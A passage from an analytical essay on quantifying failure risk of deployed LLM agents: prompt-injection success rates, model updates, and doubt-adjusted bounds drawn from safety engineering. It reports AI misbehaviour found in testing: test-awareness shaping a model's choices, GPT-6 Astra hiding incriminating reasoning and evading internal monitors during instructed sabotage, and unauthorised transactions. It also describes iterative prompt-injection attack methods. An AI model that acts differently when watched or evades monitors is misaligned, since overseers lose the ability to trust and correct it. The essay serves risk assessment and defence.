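An agent could pass thousands of tasks for the same reason, such as recognising that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the language model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier language models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount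 the audit results.

### Attackers choose the inputs

An average failure rate over ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail when somebody is trying to make it fail. Suppose one odd phrase always gets the refund agent to break its policy. If honest customers use that phrase once in a million requests, it causes about one violation every five months. A fraudster who discovers the phrase can use it a thousand times in a day, then try it on every other company that uses the same agent.

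Prompt-injection tests often report how likely an attack is to succeed within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan runs such tests, as well as public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Gray Swan's results for OpenAI's language models. The figures for Anthropic's models come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat (Opus 4.6) and The Decoder (Opus 5).

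| Language model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
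| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

Resistance to attacks has improved quickly, but the success rate still depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 78.6% after about eight. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios withstand many attempts while others are easy to attack, and a real attacker can look for the easy ones.

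Anthropic also reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent random samples of the attacks a deployer will face, the zero-failure bound would allow an attack success rate of up to 2.3%. They are not random samples, because attackers will keep inventing new methods.

The deployer has to know how often people will attack to convert an attack success rate into a number of violations. Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts in OpenAI's own automated tests of prompt injection. If 200 of the deployer's tasks each month contained an attack of the same difficulty, about five would succeed in a year. If attackers noticed that the agent paid out money and raised the number to 20,000 a month, about 42 would succeed every month, more than twice the total the vendor's claim allows. The deployer can't estimate the number of attacks from past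 traffic alone, because it depends partly on how profitable they are.

The success rate also depends on the skill of the attacker in the test. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) describes a test by the security company Snyk in which a language model attacks an AI agent. The attacking model sees how the agent responded, revises its attack and tries again from the same starting point until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. A stronger attacker, a larger budget or different instructions to the agent can raise the measured rate. The paper suggests judging security mainly by how much effort the best known attack takes, as cryptographers do. This measure seems more useful than a single probability, provided testers keep looking for better attacks.

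Solko-Breslin and colleagues' worst-case bound holds only if attackers can't change how often the tools fail. The researchers justify this condition by assuming either that attackers can't influence a tool's inputs or that the tool resists manipulation, and they leave others to test that assumption. In their two-file example, an attacker who could make the redaction tool miss everything in file A would raise the worst-case chance of a leak from 30% to 100%.

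### How much of a test record survives an update

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, then announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A deployer that switched to each new version on its release day would have run about 450,000 tasks on Fable 5.1 before replacing it. That is more than enough to check a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but the record is for a model the deployer no longer uses.

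Newer versions are usually safer, though not in every respect. On Snyk's risk scale, where lower is better, OpenAI's models improved from 221 for GPT-5 to 136 for GPT-5.2 and 92 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reported, but refused malicious requests in agent tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. On tests of safe coding and computer use, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

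Changing an agent's instructions can matter as much as changing its language model, and the two changes can interact. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces on tasks designed to make mistakes likely, with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
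| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths for Sol but by little more than a third for Astra. A deployer that had tested its instructions only on Sol would have overestimated how much they would help Astra. The rates of unauthorised transactions are far higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary work, because the tasks were deliberately difficult.

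Updating an agent can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. If the deployer's second safeguard reads the agent's reasoning, an update could therefore improve the agent while raising the safeguard's miss rate. The deployer has to measure that rate again after an update, even if the safeguard's code is the same.

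Some of the old evidence may still be useful. Suppose the old agent passed 30,000 tasks without a failure, giving 95% confidence in the vendor's claim, and the deployer is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so even before testing the new version, the deployer can be at least 85% confident that it meets the claim. But repeating the whole test takes less than a week, so there is little reason to rely on the old results for ordinary failures.

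Old evidence is more useful for failures too rare to test again and for parts of the system that haven't changed. A payment check that blocks every refund above $100 works the same whichever language model sends the request. A check that looks for suspicious wording may have a different miss rate if the new agent words its requests differently.

Even an agent that never changes can become less safe as attackers learn. Once language models resist all the old attacks in a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests for this reason, and Hofer and colleagues expect to strengthen their attacker over time. A falling success rate across several years may therefore partly reflect changes in the tests.

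### How agents compare with the regulated fields

AI agents are easier to test in large numbers than nuclear plants, medical devices or automated vehicles, but it is easier to apply an old failure rate to future use for those three technologies.

| | Nuclear plants | Medical devices | Automated vehicles | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable design | Operate for decades, with controlled changes | Fairly stable, with planned software updates | Frequent software releases | New language models every few months, with changes to instructions and tools in between |
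| Known operating conditions | Mostly narrow, but extreme natural events are hard to predict | Stated patients and uses, though the mix differs between clinics | Limited service areas, with surprises such as roadworks | Open-ended requests that differ between deployers |
| Independence | Shared causes are common, and maintenance records help analysts estimate them | Separate hardware can back up the software | Every car on a release shares its software faults | Copies share a language model, and different language models share errors |
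| Adversaries | Usually outside the accident calculation | Possible on connected devices, but outside most failure estimates | Possible, but outside the crash comparison | Common wherever an agent handles money, secrets or untrusted text |
| Failure history | Few severe accidents, but decades of component data | Trial results for diagnostic AI, and incomplete incident reports for other devices | Hundreds of millions of miles, but few deaths to count | Many test results, but little published data from real use |

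## Adding doubt about the model to the number

The vendor's claim of 1 in 10,000 holds only if the assumptions behind the test are right, and its 95% confidence level does not cover the chance that they are wrong. To allow for that chance, a deployer also needs to estimate how likely the argument behind the claim is to be wrong, and how often the agent might fail if it is.

### When the argument may be flawed

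Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine these two estimates with the calculated probability:

P(failure) = P(failure given sound) × P(sound) + P(failure given flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument is "sound" if it has no serious error. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the total comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise calculation would hardly reduce it. The same reader would barely change an estimate of 10%, so the correction matters mainly for very small probabilities.

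P(flawed) is the model doubt, the probability that the risk model or the argument is wrong in a way that matters. Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected figures from other careful work:

| Kind of work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, formally retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
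| Drug doses given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use, when audited | About 88% |

Most of these errors probably did little harm, and the 11% were largely slips in rounding and copying. But retractions understate the rate of serious error, because someone has to notice the flaw first. The figures make it hard for the deployer to defend a value below 1 in 1,000 for its doubt about the model, though they don't tell it what value to use.

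A failure probability can be wrong because of an error in the background theory, the risk model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left one reaction out of their risk model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. An agent vendor could make the same three kinds of error by assuming that past requests predict future ones, leaving a type of request out of the test, or dividing by the wrong number of tasks.

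Small chances of error add up over a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create a particle that would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. One analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the upper bound from the analysis.

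The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar criticism at the time in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), pointing out that a bound is no more trustworthy than the hypotheses behind it. One safety argument relied on the Moon having survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but the Moon's surface is rich in iron, and the collider would use gold. The comparison closest to the real experiment gave no useful bound, and the safety report's summary omitted this caveat.

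Five years after the collider started running, two other researchers found a further gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. They corrected the argument and estimated a lower risk, below 1 in a trillion per year. An argument can therefore be flawed even though the system is safe, so the formula needs a separate estimate of how often the system fails when the argument is flawed.

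Sometimes a system turns out worse than its analysis predicted. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow substantially exceeded the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) recounts that Boeing's safety analyses likewise underestimated the risk from the 737 MAX's flight-control software and did not fully consider how it could fail. These cases are famous because the analyses failed, so they show that expert analyses can be badly wrong but can't be used to estimate how often.

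### A bound when nothing else is known

Suppose an assessor will say only one thing about a system: that its failure probability is at most y, with doubt x. In their 2011 paper, Bishop and colleagues work out the highest failure probability compatible with that statement. If the claim is right, which has probability 1 − x, the worst case is a failure probability of exactly y. If it is wrong, the worst case is a system that always fails. The average is

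(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Given the stated beliefs, the assessor can use this figure as the probability of failure on the next demand and be sure that it is not too low.

The bound is usually far too high to be useful. With 5% doubt about the vendor's claim, it is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or about 5%, which allows 10,019 violations a month instead of 20. The bound can never be lower than the doubt, so to use a figure of 1 in 1,000, an assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the true value is below 1 in 10,000. The reasoning at Sizewell B included the same tenfold step.

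### Adding a fallback bound

Few people believe that an agent would break the refund policy in every task if its vendor had made a mistake in testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace the assumption of certain failure with a fallback bound, a weaker limit that the assessor still believes if the main claim is wrong. If the fallback bound is q, the doubt-adjusted bound is

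(1 − x) × y + x × q

With 99% confidence in a claim of 1 in a billion, and a fallback of 1 in 1,000, this gives

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the original claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example with airliners. If 90% of newly certified types have an accident in at most 1 in 10 million flights, and the other 10% in 1 in 100, a passenger who knows nothing more about a new type accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

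For the refund agent, 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 and a fallback of 1 in 100 give

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 6 in 10,000. The deployer should allow for 119 violations a month instead of 20. Other combinations give these monthly figures:

| Doubt about the claim | Fallback 1 in 1,000 | Fallback 1 in 100 | No fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 40 | 2,020 |
| 5% | 29 | 119 | 10,019 |
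| 20% | 56 | 416 | 40,016 |

The figure of 119 violations a month averages two possibilities. If the claim is right, there will be about 20 or fewer, and if it is wrong, there could be 2,000. The average is the right figure for estimating expected losses, but a deployer with only enough staff to investigate 119 violations would be overwhelmed by 2,000.

Strengthening the main claim lowers the bound much less than strengthening the fallback. If the vendor improved its claim to 1 in a million and the doubt stayed at 5%, the bound would fall from 119 a month to 100. Keeping the original claim but improving the fallback to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 29. The deployer should therefore ask what would still limit the damage if the vendor's test were worthless.

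A hard limit outside the agent can support a fallback. If the payment system stops after 2,000 refunds a month, forbidden refunds can't exceed 1 in 100 tasks, whatever the agent does. A second test can also support a fallback, but not if it shares the main test's weakness. For example, a judge that misses forbidden refunds in 30,000 tasks will also miss them in another 300.

Strigini notes that safety analyses often contain material that would support such backup claims. This material is logically unnecessary if the main claim is certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider has this structure, with three arguments: any microscopic black holes would evaporate; if they did not, they would be harmless for another reason; and if both of those arguments fail, the survival of dense stars limits the danger. *Doubt in Safety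 Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) shows that even modest backup claims improve the bound during early operation.

Assessors can also use several fallbacks. Suppose the deployer gives the main claim a 95% chance and divides the remaining 5% into a 4% chance that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is no worse than 1 in 100. The bound becomes 19 + 8 + 20 = 47 violations a month, compared with 119 for the single fallback.

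Doubt-adjusted bounds are safe to add together, but multiplying them can give an answer that is too low. Imagine a harm that requires two copies of the agent to fail on the same task. Multiplying 0.000595 by itself gives 0.35 in a million. But if one flaw would invalidate the claims for both copies, the correct figure is

0.95 × 0.0001² + 0.05 × 0.01² ≈ 0.000005

or 5 in a million, 14 times as high. This holds even if the copies fail independently once their rates are fixed. It is the state-of-knowledge correlation that nuclear analysts have to correct for, with doubt about an argument in place of doubt about a diesel generator.

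### How safe operation lowers the bound

A system that always fails can't get through even one demand. Each success therefore rules out some of the worst possibilities, and the bound falls quickly. Bishop and colleagues calculated the effect for a claim that a system fails on at most 0.0005 of demands:

| Demands without failure | Bound at 90% initial confidence | Bound at 99% initial confidence |
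|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0268 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. After n successes, the assessor gives less weight to each possible failure rate p, in proportion to (1 − p)^n, which is the chance that a system with that rate would have passed. The worst case for the doubted part then moves from certain failure to a rate of about 1 in n. Much higher rates would probably have shown themselves by now, and much lower ones would do less harm. For more than about ten demands, the bound is roughly

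y + x / (2.7 × (1 − x) × n)

It approaches y but never goes below it, because the assessor has not said how likely the rate is to be lower than the claim.

For the refund agent, with 5% doubt, the same method gives these monthly figures:

| Tasks without a violation | No fallback | Fallback 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,019 | 119 |
| 10 | 382 | 110 |
| 100 | 58 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 24 |

After about 100 tasks without a failure, the fallback makes no difference, because that record already makes failure rates above 1 in 100 unlikely. The deployer handles 1,000 tasks in under four hours, so it could remove most of the effect of its doubt in an afternoon. An airline has to wait much longer. In the 2024 paper's example, an assessor with 80% confidence in a claim of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free flights to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000.

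The afternoon is enough only if the tasks represent later use and someone detects every violation. Requests on a quiet Tuesday may not resemble those in the week after Christmas. If the vendor's judge also checks the live tasks and misses the same violations as before, the clean record reflects the same mistake. Operation readily exposes a high rate of visible failures, so the remaining doubts are mainly about hidden ones.

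The system must also stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

Their main finding is that an assessor who ignores the type of failure can make an optimistic claim even with a method designed to be cautious. In their example, a safety monitor in an automated car can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. If the monitor has never failed, distinguishing the two makes no difference. After one failure, restoring 95% confidence can require a thousand times as much further failure-free operation when the analysis distinguishes them as when it doesn't, and under weaker starting beliefs no amount is enough. A deployer should therefore record whether a violation was a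 forbidden refund or a privacy breach, even if the vendor's claim covers both.

The figures for clean operation no longer apply once a violation occurs. At the claimed limit, a violation occurs about once in 10,000 tasks, so the deployer will soon have failures to count and can estimate the rate directly. The bound is most useful in the first hours after a release, or for failures so rare that none is expected for years.

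An assessor who thinks the system may have no faults can arrive at a failure probability lower than the original claim. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident in the claim of 0.0005, and that 99% includes a 90% chance that the system has no faults. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the bound in Bishop and colleagues' calculation is 0.000032, less than a tenth of the claim. Such a strong belief that the system has no faults is reasonable for a short, formally verified payment check, but not for a language model.

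### Where the doubt figure comes from

The best evidence would be a record of how often similar claims have failed. Bishop and colleagues recommend studying that history for each kind of system and claim, and Strigini mentions work on airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an approved aircraft. LLM agents have hardly any such history. Suppose deployers had checked 40 published vendor claims and found 3 badly wrong. The observed rate would be 7.5%, but the 95% upper bound would be about 18%. With a fallback of 1 in 100, the observed rate gives 169 violations a month and the upper bound gives 376. Even a modest public record would therefore be valuable, provided it also included the claims that turned out to be right.

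Without a record, assessors can examine the argument in the safety case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking these cases. Reviewers first check that the conclusion follows from the claims that support it. They then search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step could be wrong, and either refute each one or change the case. They assign probabilities only after these checks.

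There are two ways to combine the probabilities. The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part. The sum of doubts adds up the doubts, and it is more cautious because the result holds however the doubts are related. If the vendor's case has seven parts, each with 99.3% confidence, the rules give

0.993⁷ = 95.2% and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 95.1%

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, reached this result for a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in parts that involve judgements about the future, and a whole case has many more than seven parts. With 90% confidence in each of the seven, the product would be 48%. Independent arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it, because the claim can still be supported if one of them fails.

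Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values "carry little significance". They use the values to compare arguments and to decide where more evidence would help. Under their rules, deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence, unless a reviewer notices that the conclusion no longer follows. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who studied 12 other ways to calculate confidence in safety cases and got implausible results from all 12 by altering the proponents' own examples. A deployer should therefore treat 95% from such a calculation as a rough judgement, and focus more on which parts of the argument had the largest doubts.

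To make the judgements easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had several language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Others can rerun the exercise and inspect the reasoning, which is harder with a human panel. But the models can give the same wrong estimate every time, especially since language models tend to share errors. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company search for defeaters, which seems a better safeguard against the company's blind spots.

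A safety case may be polished even when there is substantial doubt about it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that companies under time pressure can now use AI to generate coherent documents that nobody fully understands. They propose that the person who approves a system should show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, and should list what they do not understand. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested whether it measures real decision makers' understanding.

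A third source is an estimate of how much of the risk an analysis has found. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, define completeness as

completeness = risk from known causes / total risk

Early in the Space Shuttle programme, the risk assessment identified only a small fraction of the risk that later became apparent. If a risk model of the refund agent gives a violation probability of 1 in 10,000, and similar models have typically found a third of the total risk, the deployer should start from 3 in 10,000, or 60 violations a month. This corrects for ordinary omissions but not for a claim that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the deployer would still need a doubt figure and a fallback.

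Everett and Dezfuli also compare the calculation with the record of similar systems. Launch vehicles have historically failed in at least about 1 in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt any analysis that put a new design's failure probability below 1 in 500. Similarly, if every earlier agent the deployer used violated policy in about 1 in 2,000 tasks, a claim of 1 in 10,000 for the next one needs unusually good evidence.

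### Objections to quantifying doubt

The doubt figure is itself a guess. With a fallback of 1 in 100, raising the doubt from 1% to 20% raises the monthly figure from 40 to 416, and no calculation can settle which doubt is right. A vendor could also pick a low doubt to get the answer it wants. But a deployer that uses the vendor's figure directly in effect assumes zero doubt, which is a worse guess. Using the formula at least lets other people see the guess and dispute it.

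Bishop and colleagues suggest that the resistance is partly psychological. Many people accept that a safe system has a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when that probability is itself uncertain. Officials may also not want to defend a decision that sounds like gambling with lives. These are reasons to expect people to report doubt poorly, but they don't show that the numbers people would report are any good.

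The estimate of doubt could also be wrong, as could any estimate of that further doubt. In practice, the deployer can average these further doubts into the first estimate. If the doubt is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the deployer can use 11%, which gives 238 violations a month. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would still raise the probability in their example from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. The doubts have no logical end, but the deployer can stop when considering another one would no longer change its decision.

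Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every action just because each has some tiny chance of disaster. In their example, dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, which means the two risks cancel. The deployer of the refund agent can apply the same test to the alternative. If human staff handle the refunds, the estimate of their error rate could also be wrong, so the fair comparison is between the two figures after adjusting both for doubt.

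The objection has more force where the stakes are extreme. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They found no good argument for a probability that low. They concluded that physicists should not settle the matter alone, not that the machine must stay off. This advice is sensible, but the decision still depends on a number that, as they admit, nobody knows how to estimate.

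The remaining objection is that the bound is too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues call the version without a fallback or any operating experience too conservative to be practically useful. More generally, a flaw in the argument could mean that the system is safer than claimed. Ord and colleagues answer that when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This is convincing for a claim of 1 in a billion but less so for 1 in 10,000, where a badly tested agent could well fail less often than its vendor claims. In that case the deployer should treat 119 as a ceiling on the expected number, not as a best estimate.

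### Ranges of probability

An assessor who can't justify a single figure for their doubt can report a range instead. They calculate the answer under every set of beliefs that fits the evidence, a method called imprecise probability. HIP-LLM uses this method to produce its ranges for optimists and sceptics, and Salako and Muhammad place their worst-case method in the same family.

With 5% doubt and a fallback of 1 in 100, the deployer has not said how far the rate lies below the claimed bound if the claim is right, or below the fallback if it is wrong. At best, the agent never fails if the claim is right and fails only slightly more than 1 in 10,000 times if it is wrong, which gives one violation a month. At worst there are 119, so the doubt-adjusted bound is the top of the range. If the deployer can say only that its doubt is between 1% and 20%, the range widens to between one violation every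 five months and 416 a month.

A range that wide shows the deployer how little the claim has established, which a single figure of 119 would hide. It also avoids inventing detail, but it doesn't settle what to do. A cautious deployer will plan for the top of the range, which is a doubt-adjusted bound anyway, while one that plans for the middle has chosen a set of beliefs without saying so. Ranges are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate. Here, learning whether the doubt is nearer 1% or 20% could change the top of the range tenfold, while a larger test of the same kind would hardly change it.

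The failure probability could exceed even the top of the range. Salako and Muhammad point out that a worst-case result is guaranteed only for the evidence and statistical assumptions that went into it.

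## Reporting the number and the doubt together

A deployer that allows for 119 violations a month can budget for its losses, but the figure doesn't show how much anyone knows about the agent. The figure would be the same for an agent shown by thorough testing to fail on 6 in 10,000 tasks and for one that probably fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 but might fail on 1 in 100. Climate scientists, medical researchers, food safety assessors and intelligence analysts face the same problem, and each has its own way of reporting a probability along with the quality of the evidence for it.

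### Scales for likelihood and evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Its likelihood terms have fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. In 2013 the IPCC assessed how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It called warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C "likely" with high confidence and warming of more than 6°C "very unlikely" with medium confidence, so readers could see that the evidence against extreme warming was weaker. But the IPCC usually gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high, so readers seldom get a probability for the findings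 where a warning about weak evidence would matter most.

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE, which reports a treatment's estimated effect as a number and rates the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flawed studies, inconsistent results, evidence from the wrong patients or treatments, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. The rating for the agent vendor's test could be lowered once if its judge misses violations and again if its tasks differ from the deployer's. GRADE doesn't completely separate the estimate from the rating of its evidence, because imprecision lowers the rating and also widens the interval around the estimate. A reader who sees both may count it twice.

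The ratings are also weak predictors of which results will hold up. In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016) prepared 160 summaries of better or worse evidence on medical questions that had high-quality answers. Professional reviewers graded the summaries using an American version of GRADE. The researchers then checked whether better grades went to the estimates that agreed with the high-quality answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

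The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) comes closest to a doubt-adjusted bound. Under its 2018 guidance, assessors list everything that could make their conclusion wrong, then give a single probability that accounts for as many of these uncertainties as they can. For instance, they might be 90% to 95% certain that consumers' exposure to a chemical is below the safe limit. They describe any remaining uncertainties in words. The probability holds only if those uncertainties turn out not to matter, so a reader who skips the description will be too confident.

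American intelligence analysts, like the IPCC, have separate terms for likelihood and confidence. A 2015 directive forbids them to put both in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) examines how this confusion affected the search for Osama bin Laden. In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and Obama reportedly concluded that the odds were 50-50. The disagreement showed that the evidence was thin, but thin evidence is not a reason to move every probability towards one half. A deployer who changed the vendor's claimed probability to one half would expect 100,000 violations a month.

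A reader could also make the opposite mistake with an agent and find "Violations are very unlikely (low confidence)" doubly reassuring because both ratings are low. But low confidence should make the deployer more worried.

None of these vocabularies can express a claim of 1 in 10,000. The lowest terms used by the IPCC and EFSA cover 0 to 1%, or up to 2,000 violations a month. The lowest term in American intelligence, "almost no chance", means 1% to 5%. So the vendor should state the failure rate as a number and use words only to describe the evidence.

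### How people read words and numbers

In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the warning, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

Defining the words helps only if readers see the definitions as they read. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the American intelligence terms. Without definitions, 32% of interpretations matched the official meanings, compared with 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets after each term. A table that readers could click to open, or a note that appeared when they pointed at the term, made little difference. A glossary at the back of a long system card would probably help even less.

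In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's verbal terms for probability. Their interpretations were, on average, closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but less so when the numerical ranges appeared beside the terms. If a rare failure were described only in words, this tendency would lead readers to overestimate the risk.

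*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in which disclosing uncertainty about a figure only slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source. Participants, including some on the BBC News website, read figures on topics such as unemployment and global warming. The figures appeared alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal caveat that they could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly when the caveat was verbal. These results are relevant to vendors, who may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

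*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with 10,519 people in several countries. Adding a range to COVID-19 statistics slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In further experiments, saying that the number was uncertain without giving a range sometimes reduced trust in both, though again only slightly. These results support giving a range instead of a vague caveat. They may not fully apply to AI vendors, since readers have more reason to distrust a company selling something than a statistics office.

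Rating the evidence itself can reduce trust more. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people. People trusted a piece of health information less, and relied on it less, when the evidence behind it was labelled low quality. Labelling the evidence high quality made no significant difference compared with saying nothing about its quality. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise, so a vendor that publishes a bare claim looks better than one that admits its evidence is weak. Buyers can remove this advantage by asking every vendor the same questions about its evidence.

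Numbers also protect a vendor's credibility after a failure. *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) found that after an improbable event, people lost less faith in a forecaster who had given a numerical forecast. An agent at the claimed limit will produce a violation on most working days. The first one might make a customer feel misled if the vendor had called violations "very unlikely" instead of saying "up to 20 a month".

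Expert readers also respond to numbers differently from words. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals probabilities as either numbers or words. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating. A deployer could therefore ask for a numerical estimate of model doubt and still be suspicious of a very low answer.

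### Risk and evidence in AI companies' reports

Anthropic's main public safety assessments give a verbal rating instead of a failure probability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's language models would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a rating of "low" to a similar risk, that of language models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

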